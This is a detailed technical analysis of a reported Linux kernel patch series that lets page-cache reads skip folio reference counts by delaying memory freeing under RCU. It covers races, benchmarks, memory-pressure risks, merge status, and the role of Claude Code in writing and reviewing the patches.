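| A finishes | The count falls to 0, and the kernel frees the memory | A returns the mixed data | A leaves the RCU section, and the kernel frees the memory after the grace period |

Under the naive scheme, A could recheck the index after the copy and find the folio gone. But by then the eight bytes of email are already in the program's buffer, where another thread of the same program can read them. Torvalds called this leak "fatal" in October 2025.

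Under both the old and new schemes, A returns 16 bytes from a file that is already empty. This is acceptable because the read and the truncation overlapped, and the program gets the same data it would have got by reading a moment earlier.

The outcome is also safe if B is faster. Suppose B truncates the file after A has found the folio but before A has copied anything. Under the old scheme, A detects the truncation before copying, starts over and finds an empty file. Under the new scheme, A can go on and copy the old data, since it is unchanged. If B has removed the folio before A looks for it, A finds nothing in the index under either scheme.

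What A returns depends on when the new code reads the file's length. The old code reads it after finding the folio and before copying. If the new code does the same, A may read the full length and return 16 bytes, as in the table. If the new code reads the length after the copy, A will read a length of zero and return nothing, although 16 bytes of old data are already in the program's buffer. Torvalds worried about that mismatch in 2025. It would be a small flaw compared with leaking an email, but the published accounts of the commit do not rule it out.

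Delayed freeing does not help when a truncation leaves part of the folio in use. If B shortens the photo to eight bytes instead of zero, A can end up with eight bytes of photo and eight zeros, the kind of mixture Chinner complained about. Holding a reference would not prevent this either, because a reference doesn't stop other threads from writing to the folio. Nothing in the reports suggests that the new series removes such mixtures.

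### When the program's buffer is missing

In the example, A's own buffer was already in memory, but this isn't always the case. A newly reserved large buffer often has no physical memory behind it until something writes to it, and the kernel may have moved an older buffer to disk. Normally, the first attempt to write to such a buffer causes a page fault. The kernel interrupts the copy, finds memory, reads any old contents back from disk, and resumes the copy. The thread may have to sleep in the meantime.

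An RCU reader may not sleep like this. In the simplest form of RCU, a reader never gives up its core, so when a core switches to another thread, the kernel treats that core's earlier readers as finished. If A slept during the copy, its core would switch and the kernel would count A as finished. The kernel might then reuse the folio while A still had eight bytes to copy from it.

Other forms of RCU keep track of readers that lose their core, but even with those, a reader that sleeps during a page fault could block the machine. The page fault needs free memory, but that memory may not be freed until a grace period ends, and the grace period can't end until the reader finishes.

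Torvalds's series first tries to copy the data without holding a reference. As Antipov describes it, if the destination page is absent, the copy fails and the kernel falls back to the old mechanism, in which the thread holds a reference instead of relying on RCU and can therefore sleep for as long as the page fault takes. For such attempts, the kernel usually disables page fault handling during the copy. If a page is absent, the copying function then stops and returns the number of bytes left to copy, and the thread doesn't sleep.

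The failed attempt is wasted work, so these reads become slower than before. The kernel could check for a missing page before each copy, but that would add work to every read to avoid a problem that few reads have.

A buffer can also span two pages, with only the second one missing. The copy then fails after the first few bytes. The old path could restart from the first byte or continue where the copy stopped. Both are safe, but if another thread changed the file in between, continuing could combine bytes from before and after the change. Antipov does not discuss this case.

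The reports mention only one reason for falling back, a missing destination, but there must be others. If the file's data is not in the cache or is still being read from disk, the kernel has to wait for the disk, which it can't do as an RCU reader. According to Linuxiac, the patches let "certain reads" proceed without a reference, which is consistent with a fast path that has exceptions.

It is less clear whether large reads can use the new path. It has no stack buffer like the one that limited Shutsemau's patch to short reads. But a thread that copied several megabytes in one RCU section would delay grace periods for the whole machine, and all the memory waiting on them would be freed later. Some limit would make sense, perhaps one folio at a time. OpenNET describes the series as an optimization for reading small blocks but doesn't give a maximum size.

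### Memory reclaim, migration and splitting

Truncation goes ahead even if somebody is reading the folio. Before migrating a folio, splitting it into smaller ones, or reclaiming it because memory is short, however, the existing kernel "freezes" its reference count. It does this by atomically setting the count to zero, but only if the count equals the expected value. If a reader holds an extra reference, the count is too high, the freeze fails, and the kernel leaves the folio alone for the time being.

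The reference count doesn't include a reader that holds no reference, so the freeze succeeds and the kernel proceeds while the reader is still copying. Dickins's objection to Shutsemau's patch therefore applies to any design that lets readers copy data without taking a reference.

Delayed freeing is enough to make reclaim safe for readers. The kernel removes the folio from the index but can't reuse its memory until the grace period ends, so the reader can keep copying from it. The disadvantage is the delay, because reclaim happens when the kernel needs memory soon. An early version of the series ran into trouble on a system with only 2 GB of memory.

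Migration should work too, provided that the kernel also waits for a grace period before freeing the old folio's memory. The kernel copies the contents to a new folio, updates the index so that new readers find the new folio, and releases the old one. A reader that had already found the old folio still has an intact copy because of the grace period. If somebody writes to the file in the meantime, the change goes to the new folio and the reader returns the older data, which is allowed because the read had already begun.

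Migration doesn't go through `page_cache_delete()`, so a delay attached only to that function would miss the old folio. A delay at the point where the kernel gives up its last reference to the folio could cover it. Antipov reports that delayed freeing interferes with some allocations of contiguous memory. The kernel often makes room for these by migrating folios, so the report is consistent with a delay that also covers migration. The report doesn't prove that the delay covers migration, because the kernel also makes room by reclaiming folios.

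Splitting is harder because waiting before freeing memory solves only part of the problem. For example, a folio might hold the first four pages of a file, 16,384 bytes in all, and a reader requests 16 bytes at position 8,192, the start of the third page. The kernel divides the position by the folio's size and uses the remainder as the distance from the start of the folio. Dividing 8,192 by 16,384 leaves a remainder of 8,192, which is correct.

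Suppose another thread splits the folio into single pages just after the reader finds it. The reader's folio is now only the first page, which is 4,096 bytes. Dividing 8,192 by 4,096 leaves a remainder of zero, so the reader copies the first 16 bytes of the file instead of the ones requested. No memory has been reassigned and nothing crashes, but the program gets the wrong data.

Splitting a folio doesn't move its data, so a split causes no problem if the reader has already worked out the address. The code could also check, before copying, that the folio still covers the requested position. The published accounts don't explain how Torvalds's series handles splitting, which is the most important open question about the read path. Hildenbrand had raised the same issue with Shutsemau's patch, which at least checked for removed folios after the copy.

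Other code also freezes reference counts. On s390, IBM's mainframe architecture, the kernel freezes a page's count before it gives the page to a protected virtual machine and loses access to it. A reader without a reference could still be copying from the page when it becomes unreadable. Antipov writes that the series needs further analysis on s390, quite possibly for this reason.

### The eight patches

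The reporters who covered the branch describe the series as a whole and don't attribute any part of the work to particular patches. They give the title of only the top commit, "mm: read from the page cache without folio references". Antipov mentions additional changes that let the series pass the test on the 2 GB system.

Kernel developers expect every patch in a series to leave a working kernel, so that they can later find the cause of a bug by testing the commits one at a time. Reading without a reference is safe only if the kernel already delays the reuse of memory. The patches that introduce the delay should therefore come first and the new read path near the end, and the top commit's title is consistent with that order. Without the other commits' titles, we can only guess how Torvalds divided the preparatory work among them.

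### Prevention instead of detection

Shutsemau's sequence counter and the new series both let readers skip the reference count, but they deal with reused memory in opposite ways. With the sequence counter, the kernel allows the reuse and tries to detect it afterwards. Ben LaHaise, another kernel developer, had used that idea before Shutsemau to speed up very small reads, by copying the data to a buffer on the stack and then looking the page up again.

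Preventing the reuse by delaying freeing lets a reader copy the data once instead of twice, without needing space on the stack. It also avoids repeating a read because of an unrelated change. The sequence counter belongs to the whole file, so a reader that relies on it at the beginning of a large video has to discard a valid copy if the kernel drops a folio at the far end.

The secret-memory crash also no longer happens, at least for memory that passes through the delay, because the kernel has to wait for the reader to finish before it can give the page to a program that would hide it.

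Torvalds's series requires a bigger change to the rest of the kernel than Shutsemau's patch does. Shutsemau's patch adds a little work when a folio leaves the cache, and the kernel can then reuse the memory at once. In Torvalds's series, the kernel has to wait before reusing page-cache memory, even on a machine where no two threads ever read the same file. The read path becomes simpler, but code that frees, moves or splits folios now has to allow for readers that hold no reference. Developers who maintain that code may find this no easier to keep in mind than the races Chinner complained about.

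Gladyshev's lower-overhead counter is a much smaller change, which reduces the contention without removing it. But it doesn't delay the reuse of memory, and migration and splitting can still detect a reader by its reference. It also helps code outside the read path that takes references in the same way. The two ideas could work together, since reads that fall back to the old path in Torvalds's series still need a reference and could take it with less overhead.

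Delayed freeing may have a use beyond fast reads. In October 2025, Torvalds had considered it mainly as a way to make `folio_try_get()` safer. If the kernel waits for a grace period before freeing page-cache memory, a lookup within one RCU section can't encounter memory that was freed and reused during that section. `folio_try_get()` would then behave much more like the similar-looking code elsewhere in the kernel. It is unclear from the reports whether Torvalds changed any other lookups in the branch or only the one for reads.

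## What the benchmarks measured

The threefold speedup comes from one very small test on one laptop. Torvalds's machine had an Intel Core i7-8565U, a low-power chip with four cores that can run eight threads at once. According to Linuxiac, all the threads repeatedly read 16 bytes from the same cached file on the ext4 filesystem, with some of the kernel's security mitigations turned off. The file fits in a single page, so on an unmodified kernel every read changes the same reference count, which probably shows the contention about as clearly as any test could.

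OpenNET gives the results as ranges of total reads per second across all threads. The gains and times per read below come from the midpoints of those ranges.

| Threads | Before (million reads/s) | After (million reads/s) | Gain | Time per read before | Time per read after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9–8.1 | 8.8–8.9 | 1.1× | 125 ns | 113 ns |
| 4 | 8.9–11.6 | 25–26 | 2.5× | 390 ns | 157 ns |
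| 8 | 9.9–10.4 | 30–33 | 3.1× | 790 ns | 254 ns |

The times are per thread. Eight threads that together complete 10.15 million reads per second do about 1.27 million each, so each read takes a thread about 790 nanoseconds.

Before the change, running eight threads produced only about a quarter more reads than running one, and no more than running four. The total levelled off at about ten million reads a second, as you would expect if all the threads were waiting for the same thing. Each read changes the reference count twice, so the count changed about once every 50 nanoseconds. Falcato's counter benchmark, run on a different laptop, gave a similar figure for the kernel's existing way of raising the count, with one attempt succeeding about every 42 nanoseconds when 16 threads were running.

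The unpatched results for four threads vary widely, and the published accounts don't give the number of runs. This hardly affects the comparison, because even the slowest patched result is more than twice as fast as the fastest unpatched one.

The small single-thread gain has a different cause. A single thread faces no contention, so the 12 nanoseconds saved per read must come from doing less work. Each read performs two fewer atomic operations and probably skips a second lookup in the file's index. Any small read of cached data could benefit, whether or not another thread is using the file.

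### Compared with perfect scaling

If four threads didn't slow each other down, they would do four times as many reads as one, or about 35.4 million per second with the patches. They did 25 to 26 million, about 72% of that. Without the patches, they did about 32% of the 32 million that perfect scaling would have given. The patches therefore recovered somewhat more than half of the shortfall.

The rest may have little to do with the kernel. Intel rates this chip at up to 4.6 GHz when one core is busy, but with all four busy it has to slow down to stay within its power and heat limits. A drop to 3.3 GHz would explain the whole gap. Nobody has published the clock speeds during the test, so the slowdown could also come from something the threads still share.

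The chip has only four cores, so eight times the single-thread result would be an unfair target for eight threads. Two threads on one core compete for its arithmetic units and small caches. With the patches, going from four threads to eight raised the result by about 24%, which is normal for this kind of sharing. The eight threads therefore seem to be limited mainly by the cores.

Disabling mitigations is a reasonable way to isolate the code under test, but it probably makes the gain look larger than it would be for most people, who leave them on. Each of these reads is a separate call into the kernel, and many mitigations add work to such calls. If they added 100 nanoseconds per call, a number chosen only for illustration, one thread would need 225 nanoseconds per read before the change and 213 after, so its gain would shrink from 11% to under 6%. Eight unpatched threads might not get any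 slower, because they spend much of their time waiting anyway, but eight patched threads would go from 254 to at least 354 nanoseconds per read. The threefold gain would then shrink to little more than twofold.

### The figure of 99.92 percent

To explain the speedup, OpenNET reports that eight threads reading 16 bytes at a time spend 99.92% of the time waiting for access to the reference count. The user stuzer repeated this figure on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU in *Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* (2026), but gives OpenNET as the source, so the post doesn't independently confirm it.

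The number can't be a share of running time. If it were, a thread would spend only 0.08% of its 790 nanoseconds on the read itself. That is 0.6 nanoseconds, or about three clock cycles, to enter the kernel, find the folio, copy the data and return. The same work takes 113 nanoseconds with one thread and the new code. Removing the wait would also have made reads more than a thousand times faster, but the patches made them about three times faster, cutting the time per read from about 790 to 254 nanoseconds. The counting and the waiting it causes therefore probably took about two thirds of the time.

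The 99.92% is more likely a share of memory accesses. Linux's profiling tool, `perf`, has a mode for finding contended cache lines. It samples loads that hit a line another core has just modified, and lists the percentage that went to each line. In this test, nearly all of those loads should go to the line with the folio's reference count, so 99.92% would be unsurprising. It would show that Torvalds had found the right cache line, but it would not measure how much time the threads lost there. This is an inference, because none of the reports reproduces the profiler's output.

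### The 23-fold figure

The "23x performance leap" in the Tom's Hardware headline is harder to explain. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, which credits Tom's Hardware as its source, reports in *A Linux alkotója is lelkesen fejleszt AI segítségével* that Torvalds measured the gain himself but expected a much smaller one in practice, because the synthetic test runs the system at full load. The article doesn't name a processor or a number of cores. A French article on Developpez.com, *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif pour le noyau*, has the same figure in its headline, and its summary also warns that the real effect will probably be much smaller.

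The 23-fold gain doesn't fit the laptop results. The best patched result for eight threads is 3.3 times the worst unpatched one. Even if each of the eight threads had run as fast as one thread alone, they would have reached 71 million reads per second in total, about seven times the unpatched rate. The figure must come from a different test, a different machine, or a mistake.

A 23-fold gain would be possible on a large server. On Gladyshev's 192-core AMD machine with an unmodified kernel, 353 threads together did about 771,000 reads per second, fewer than one thread alone. Multiplying that by 23 gives about 17.7 million, which 17 threads could manage if they scaled perfectly. On Gladyshev's smaller machine, with 24 Intel cores, even perfect scaling would have brought at most a 14-fold gain. The result would therefore depend heavily on the number of cores. Without knowing whose test it was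 and on what machine, readers can't do much with the 23-fold figure, and the laptop figures are more reliable.

### Reads that became slower

Linuxiac reports that the patches add overhead in some cases, "especially when reads encounter missing memory pages". These reads fall back to the old path because their destination buffer is not in memory yet. Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET gives a figure for the slowdown.

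Without one, it is only possible to say when the trade would be worthwhile. In a single-threaded program, each successful fast read saves about 12 nanoseconds. If a failed attempt wasted 100 nanoseconds, also an invented number, the program would break even when about one read in nine failed. Most programs reuse their buffers, so far fewer of their reads would fail. A program that allocates a new large buffer for every read could lose time every time, although the page fault itself would probably take longer than the failed attempt.

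Reads can also fall back for other reasons, and Shutsemau's 2025 patch gives some idea of how much a failed shortcut slows them. Reads of 4,096 bytes didn't fit in that patch's buffer, so they went through an extra check before taking the old path. Shutsemau found that they were just under 2% slower with 16 threads reading separate one-page files. Reads of 32,768 bytes from a shared 1-megabyte file looked 4.5% slower, but the results varied by about 10% from run to run, so that slowdown may not be real. Torvalds's code is different, and the accounts of the branch include no results for reads larger than 16 bytes.

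Linuxiac also lists the performance loss from delaying memory reuse among the unresolved issues, again without a number. The laptop benchmark shows the benefit of delayed freeing but could hardly have measured this loss. The new design adds work when the kernel drops pages from the cache, and the test reads one page that stays in the cache throughout.

### Which programs read like this

Tom's Hardware gives shared libraries, databases and web servers as examples of where many processors may read the same file. Processors do read the same files in these cases, but often not through the code that Torvalds changed.

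A shared library is a file of code that many programs use. When a program starts, it reads the first few hundred bytes of each library with ordinary read calls, and if hundreds of programs start at once, those reads resemble the benchmark. The program then maps the library into its own address space and uses it there without read calls. A mapping can last for days, so it needs a real reference to the folio, and RCU can't replace that.

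Some databases bypass the page cache, and many others keep frequently used data in their own memory and ask the kernel only for the rest, usually several kilobytes at a time. SQLite, the small database inside most phones and browsers, does something close to the test. In its default mode, it reads 16 bytes from the first page of the database file at the start of a transaction to check whether another process has changed the file. But it also locks the file each time, which involves shared data too, so faster reads would remove only part of the delay.

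Many web servers send files with a system call that passes the cached pages straight to the network code without copying them into the server's memory. The network hardware may need the pages long after the call returns, so the kernel has to hold references to them. A server that encrypts the data itself reads it normally, but typically in blocks of many kilobytes, where copying takes most of the time.

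Wilcox made the same point in April 2026, during discussion of Gladyshev's patch, when he asked whether the reads had to be small for the reference count to be the bottleneck. The only real user known to have had this problem is Wilcox's customer with the random 64-byte reads, and even those reads would contend much less in a large file than in a single page.

Sharing one open file between threads could also hide the gain from a program that does make small reads of one page. Linux normally also counts references to the kernel's record of that open file, and each read changes that count, so the threads would still contend for it. Since the patched benchmark scaled well, its threads probably opened the file separately.

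The threefold gain on ext4 may shrink to very little on XFS, which is common on servers, unless somebody changes the locking too. An ordinary cached read on ext4 takes no lock on the file. XFS has traditionally taken a shared lock for each such read, partly to give readers the guarantee that Chinner defended in 2025, and taking the lock changes one more counter that all the readers share.

The test has little in common with copying large files, streaming video, reading data that isn't in memory yet, or working on many separate files. For programs that mix small reads with other work, the gain depends on how much of their time the reads take. Making the reads 3.1 times as fast speeds up the whole program by about 7% if they take 10% of its time, and by 0.7% if they take 1%. Shutsemau's patch sped up small reads of a shared page by almost the same ratio as the branch did on Torvalds's laptop,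 but shortened a kernel build by only 1.2%. That build result is probably the best available guide to what an ordinary busy computer would gain from the branch, but it is a rough one because the two designs differ.

### What a server benchmark would need to show

PCWPlus says the change should be a huge help to servers if it proves stable, and the Developpez summary also says servers would benefit most. This is reasonable, since servers have more cores to contend with each other. But the published laptop results can't confirm it, and nobody else seems to have published a benchmark of the branch by early December 2026.

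A first step would be to repeat the 16-byte test on a machine with at least a hundred cores, preferably at many thread counts, because testing at only one would miss sudden drops like those in Gladyshev's results. Running the same test with a separate file for each thread would show how much of the gain comes from removing contention. Tests with larger reads, fresh buffers, other filesystems and the usual mitigations would show where the gain disappears.

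None of this would justify the change unless a real application got faster. Wilcox's customer has a program that would be an obvious candidate. A database or web server that completes more requests per second would be more persuasive, because far more people run those.

The most important server tests would constantly bring new data into memory and drop old data, instead of reading a hot page. A server doing this would incur the overhead of delayed freeing all the time, and a small loss there could outweigh a large gain for a few programs. Kernel developers already have tests for this. In February 2024, the kernel test robot (2024), in *[linus:master] [readahead] ab4443fe3c*, an automated service that looks for performance losses in new kernel code, reported that a change to how the kernel reads ahead in files had cut throughput by 21.4%. Its five-minute test ran on a server with two Intel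 Xeon processors, 224 threads and 512 gigabytes of memory, and had programs read files twice, which put pressure on the page cache. Torvalds's laptop test used a single cached page, so it could not have detected a loss like that.

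## Known problems, review and merge status

Torvalds's commit message lists known problems, which Rudra notes came from a review by Claude Code. Linuxiac summarizes them as slower performance from delaying memory reuse, memory allocation behavior, compatibility concerns and possible regressions. Antipov adds some specific cases, such as trouble on a machine with 2 GB of memory. Neither article explains the problems in detail, so their likely mechanisms have to be inferred from how Linux normally handles memory.

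### Memory that nobody can use yet

A folio that leaves the page cache can't be reused until the grace period ends, usually some milliseconds to tens of milliseconds later. The amount of memory waiting at any moment depends on how fast the kernel drops folios and how long the grace period lasts. If a laptop copying a large file drops half a gigabyte of old data per second and the grace period is 20 milliseconds, about 10 megabytes are waiting, too little to notice. With the same grace period, a file server that drops 10 gigabytes per second would have 200 megabytes waiting, still very little for a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

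These are invented round numbers, and they assume a steady flow. If somebody deletes a 1-gigabyte file that is entirely in the cache, the kernel releases all its folios almost at once, so the whole gigabyte has to wait. One slow reader can also make the grace period much longer. For example, a host may pause a virtual processor in the middle of an RCU section. If that holds up the grace period for two seconds, a virtual machine that drops half a gigabyte per second will have a gigabyte waiting instead of 10 megabytes.

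Linux can already shorten the wait with an expedited grace period. The kernel interrupts the busy cores to find out sooner whether they still have active readers, which often takes well under a millisecond. But the interruptions slow down whatever those cores are doing, so it would make sense to use expedited grace periods only when memory is short. They also don't help with the paused virtual processor, because the reader there hasn't finished.

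The delay slightly reduces performance even when plenty of memory is free. A page that the kernel has just freed is often still in the fast cache of the core that last used it, and Linux usually reuses such pages first. By the end of a grace period, other data may have pushed the page out of that cache, so the core that uses it next has to fetch it from main memory. Programs that create and delete many small temporary files, such as compilers, would probably be affected first. Freeing folios in batches would reduce the bookkeeping but wouldn't make the pages faster to access.

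### Why it matters most when memory is short

When free memory is almost gone, a thread that needs a page may have to reclaim memory itself. It drops a few dozen folios from the page cache and then tries again. Today this usually works, because the folios become free immediately.

With delayed freeing, those folios are still waiting when the thread tries again. The attempt can fail even though the thread has just released far more memory than it needs. If it fails, the thread drops more folios, which also have to wait. The kernel may discard file data that a program needs a moment later and has to read back from disk.

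If several attempts fail, the kernel can use the out-of-memory killer, which ends a program to get its memory back. The kernel first estimates whether another attempt could succeed, by adding the free memory to the memory it could still reclaim. A waiting folio belongs to neither group, so unless the new code includes such folios in the estimate, the kernel could kill a web browser even though a hundred megabytes would be free within milliseconds.

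The obvious remedy is to count the memory waiting to be freed and, when there is enough, have the thread wait for the grace period to end. Overstreet suggested such a count in 2024, along with a way to speed up RCU. But some code can't wait. A network driver handling an interrupt must get memory for an incoming packet immediately or drop the packet. The kernel keeps a small reserve for such cases, and delayed freeing might require a larger one.

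Torvalds evidently ran into some form of this problem, since the series needed extra changes before it passed the test on the 2 GB machine. The pass is encouraging, but one test can't show how the patches would behave on a cheap phone whose memory is nearly full all day.

Programs on large servers can run short of memory too, because operators often run them in containers that have their own memory limits. The kernel counts page-cache folios toward the limit of the container that brought them into memory. If it keeps counting a folio while the folio waits, a program in a full container can stall even though the server has plenty of free memory. If it stops counting immediately, the container can briefly exceed its limit. That seems the lesser harm, although operators who leave little spare memory on a server might disagree. Neither Rudra nor Linuxiac explains how the branch handles this.

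### Finding large blocks of memory

Linuxiac's "memory allocation behavior" probably includes Antipov's report that delayed freeing interferes with some allocations of contiguous memory. For example, a 2-megabyte "huge page" on a PC, which reduces the overhead of using a lot of memory, needs 512 ordinary pages in a row. If even one of them is waiting for a grace period, the kernel can't use the block.

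After migrating folios to clear such a block, the kernel checks that the whole area is free. With delayed freeing, the old copies have not been freed yet, so the check fails even though the migration succeeded. On a phone, the camera may need a large contiguous buffer, so the camera app might fail to open and then work on the second try.

Here the kernel could wait for a grace period between the migration and the check. A delay of a few milliseconds is acceptable for a camera. For huge pages the wait may not be worthwhile, because the kernel can usually fall back to ordinary pages, though the program then runs somewhat slower for no apparent reason.

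A recent problem with Linux's optional `vm.defrag_mode` setting shows how badly changes to memory allocation can go when memory is short. The setting makes the kernel try harder to keep large blocks of memory whole. At Meta, it caused severe slowdowns, heavy swapping (moving memory to disk and back) and needless out-of-memory kills on production machines that were low on memory. Johannes Weiner wrote the fix for Linux 7.3, and Andrew Morton's summary of it appears in the history of `mm/filemap.c` in the Linux kernel stable tree (2026). The setting is unrelated to RCU, but it went wrong in the conditions where delayed freeing is riskiest.

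### Compatibility

Antipov is concerned about the s390 mainframe architecture and some mechanisms for transferring data. If the s390 problem is that a page becomes unreadable when the kernel gives it to a protected virtual machine, it would affect people who run such machines on IBM mainframes. Waiting for a grace period before the handover would protect readers that have already found the page, but not later ones if the page stays in a file's index, where they can still find it. The read path would also need a way to recover from a failed copy, like the one Shutsemau proposed for secret memory.

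The data-transfer problem is probably easier. When a program uses `splice` to move a folio from one file's cache to another's, the kernel can instead copy the data into a new folio and leave the old one alone. The program gets the same result more slowly. Users of filesystems that run as ordinary programs, such as those that show a remote computer's files as a local folder, might see lower transfer speeds.

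Kernel developers often let each filesystem or architecture opt in to a new mechanism when its maintainers are ready, as they did with large folios in the page cache. Torvalds could do the same, so that reads on ext4 use the new path while an s390 machine keeps the old one. But a PC that uses the new path for even one filesystem would still need delayed freeing for that filesystem's folios.

### Regressions that tests may miss

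Some regressions would only slow reads down, for example when the program's buffer is not in memory yet. A more serious one would return wrong data in rare cases. Hugh Dickins fixed a bug of this kind in `mm/filemap.c` in the summer of 2026, and it illustrates how hard such bugs are to find.

When the kernel adds a folio to a file's index, it sometimes has to split a larger existing entry to make room. It does this in steps, temporarily rounding the folio's position down. If the index needed more memory and none was immediately available, the thread released its lock, got the memory and tried again. If another thread completed the split in the meantime, the first thread could insert its folio at the rounded-down position instead of the correct one.

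Programs on production machines occasionally crashed because part of their code was one page away from where it belonged. The crash required a temporary memory shortage and a second thread working on the same part of the same file at the wrong moment, so a normal test would almost never trigger it. Dickins's fix restores the original position before the retry.

A reader in Torvalds's branch could have a similar problem if another thread splits the folio during the read. The 16-byte benchmark couldn't reveal this, because its file fits in one page and the kernel can't split a single-page folio. A better test would fill large files with a known pattern and read them while other threads truncate the files and split and migrate the files' folios, on a machine with little memory. Debugging checks would also help. The existing check that a folio covers the requested position caught the bug Dickins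 fixed, but only on kernels with debugging turned on. Rudra says that Claude Code wrote test programs for the branch, but not whether any of them are designed to provoke such races.

### Review by other developers

The articles by Rudra, Linuxiac and OpenNET describe the branch and its commit message but not a posting to the lists for review, which is a separate step from publishing a branch. When a developer emails a series to the lists, reviewers can reply to a particular line and everyone sees the answer. Sashiko, the AI tool that found the race in Gladyshev's patch, can also examine the code.

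None of the three published reports quotes an assessment of the code by Wilcox, Hildenbrand, Shutsemau, Dickins or Morton, and none mentions a later version. All three appeared on October 12, two days after the date of the top commit, so there was little time for either, and any later replies would not be in them. The only review known from the published coverage is the one Claude Code did for Torvalds.

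Hildenbrand may be more sympathetic to this series than he was to Shutsemau's patch, since he had asked for delayed freeing first. But Torvalds would still need to convince the people who maintain migration, splitting and reclaim.

### Status in Linux 7.3 and 7.4

The series came too late for Linux 7.3. An earlier change to `mm/filemap.c`, Chi Zhiling's "mm/filemap: reduce unnecessary xarray lookups", belongs to a separate series, though people could mistake it for an early part of this one. Morton describes it as a small speedup for reading from the page cache. It reached Torvalds in August, nearly two months before the branch, in a pull of 501 commits.

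Morton's summary of that pull lists dozens of patch series, but not Gladyshev's counter. His fifth version still failed a self-test in late June, so he may have missed the deadline. The series may also have gone in by another route, but Torvalds's benchmark still showed heavy contention on a kernel based on 7.3-rc6.

There is no known record that Torvalds merged any of the eight patches into Linux 7.4, though the evidence is limited. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026), an unofficial weekly briefing, covers October 19 to 26, roughly the first half of the merge window. It counts 2,294 "meaningful" commits and describes updates for storage, USB, sound, input devices and other areas unrelated to page-cache reads. But it condenses entire pulls into a sentence or two, so it could easily have left out a small preparatory patch.

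In his introduction to the 7.4-rc2 announcement on November 8, Torvalds doesn't mention the page-cache work. He mentions memory management only as part of the last third of the changes, together with filesystems and processor architectures. The attached commit list includes a fix by Baolin Wang, "mm: memory: fix truncation removing mapped folios", which concerns the same kind of memory but isn't part of Torvalds's series. Torvalds also writes that he put off some automated updates because he didn't want to deal with them while traveling, so he may not have had much time for an experiment of his own either.

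Neither document covers the final week of the merge window or the release candidates after rc2. Settling the question would require comparing the 7.3 release with the current 7.4 candidate in the repository. Searching for the title of the top commit isn't enough, because developers often rename or combine patches before merging them. The read path is in `mm/filemap.c`, but code that delays freeing could be elsewhere, such as in `mm/folio.c`, which was called `mm/swap.c` until Linux 7.3.

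No maintainer is known to have rejected the series on the mailing list, where rejections are normally posted with reasons and often the word "NAK". Torvalds had not asked for a merge, and OpenNET wrote in October that it was unclear whether he meant the branch for mainline or only as an internal experiment. The patches could therefore be missing from 7.4 without anyone having rejected them.

Torvalds could also merge the delayed freeing first and the new read path later. Other developers could then measure the effect on memory before any program's reads depended on the delayed freeing. But merging it without the faster reads would be hard to justify, because users would get the drawbacks and little benefit except a safer `folio_try_get()`.

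By early December, Linux 7.4 was in the release-candidate phase, too late for a change like this. With the usual seven candidates, the final version would come out around December 20. The next normal opportunity to merge the series would be the merge window that opens after that release.

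## What Claude Code did and who answers for the code

Torvalds describes how he made the patches in his commit message, below the list of known problems. Linuxiac quotes him as saying that Claude Code wrote the code and test programs, did the review that produced the list, and wrote the first draft of the text, all "under my direction". He adds that the measurements "were run on my machine".

Linuxiac and Rudra both take this to mean that Torvalds ran the measurements himself. That is the natural reading, since he distinguishes them from what the tool did. But Claude Code can start programs on its user's computer, so his sentence would still be true if the tool had started the benchmarks.

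### The idea and the design

Torvalds had the idea years ago, but it is less clear who designed the patches. Somebody had to decide how the kernel recognizes memory that needs the delay, when a read falls back to the old path, and what to change so the series would pass the test on a machine with 2 GB of memory. Torvalds doesn't list design as something Claude Code did, but "direction" could mean a detailed plan or a one-sentence request followed by corrections.

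Torvalds's remarks at the Maintainers Summit, two days before the date of the commit, may help clarify what Claude Code did. The summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 kernel developers, was held in Prague on October 8. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the use of AI in the kernel, quotes LWN's report on the meeting. According to LWN, Torvalds first used an LLM on the kernel the week before, when he had the tool revise an old patch. He planned to post the resulting series at some point.

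This probably refers to the page-cache series. The timing fits, and Torvalds had already written or co-written three patches to speed up the same code. If so, Claude Code started from code that people had written, and part of the design may come from that code. But none of the three patches delayed freeing memory, so Torvalds must have worked out that part with Claude Code in October, unless he had another version that he never published.

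### The code and the checking

Torvalds attributes the code to Claude Code without qualification. Linuxiac, paraphrasing him, more cautiously says the tool did "much of the work". It isn't clear from either wording how many lines Torvalds rewrote, how often he rejected an attempt, or whether he read everything. The repository doesn't show this either, because a commit stores only the final text and one author's name, in this case Torvalds's. A log of his sessions with the tool would show more, but none is known to be public. At the summit he resisted suggestions to post the material he uses to train the tool, because he thinks each developer has to go through that process separately.

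According to an LWN passage that LPAR quotes, Torvalds ends every session with a cleanup pass of a couple of hours, in which the tool checks, for example, that the code matches the comments. This should catch comments left over from an earlier version, but we can't tell from this how much of the code Torvalds reads himself.

Claude Code wrote the patches and their test programs, then reviewed the result. If it misunderstood something at the start, the same misunderstanding could affect all three. For example, if it had assumed that the kernel never splits a folio during a read, it might have written a reader that doesn't handle splits, tests that never cause one, and a review that doesn't mention them. Programmers have the same trouble with their own code, which is why kernel developers want somebody else to review it.

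A different model would at least be likely to make different mistakes. The kernel project already uses this approach for other patches. In August, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski wrote that several leading models examine each patch to filter out problems that a model has made up (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

The benchmarks are a more independent check because their results don't depend on the tool's assessment of its own code. But they measure only speed, so a kernel that occasionally returned the wrong 16 bytes could score just as well unless the test program also compared the data.

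### AI-written, AI-assisted or vibe-coded

People often mix up three labels. Code is AI-written if a tool produced most of the final text, whoever had the idea. It is AI-assisted if a person wrote it with some help from a tool, for example to find a bug or draft a test. Vibe coding means describing the desired result to a tool and keeping the code because it seems to work, after reading little or none of it. All vibe-coded software is therefore AI-written, but a patch that a tool wrote and a developer then studied line by line is not vibe-coded.

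According to Torvalds, the branch is AI-written. The term "AI-assisted" in the Tom's Hardware headline is too weak because it suggests that he wrote most of the code with some help.

Whether Torvalds vibe-coded the patches depends on how much of the code he read, which he doesn't say. The long list of known problems comes from Claude Code's review, as does the first draft of the text around it, so the list is weak evidence that he read the code carefully. Better evidence is that he had argued about this exact code for years and would recognize many mistakes in it. He also told other developers on October 13 that he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. It would be odd if he ignored that for his own patches, although he hasn't submitted these to anyone yet. "AI-written under an expert's direction" is probably the most precise description available.

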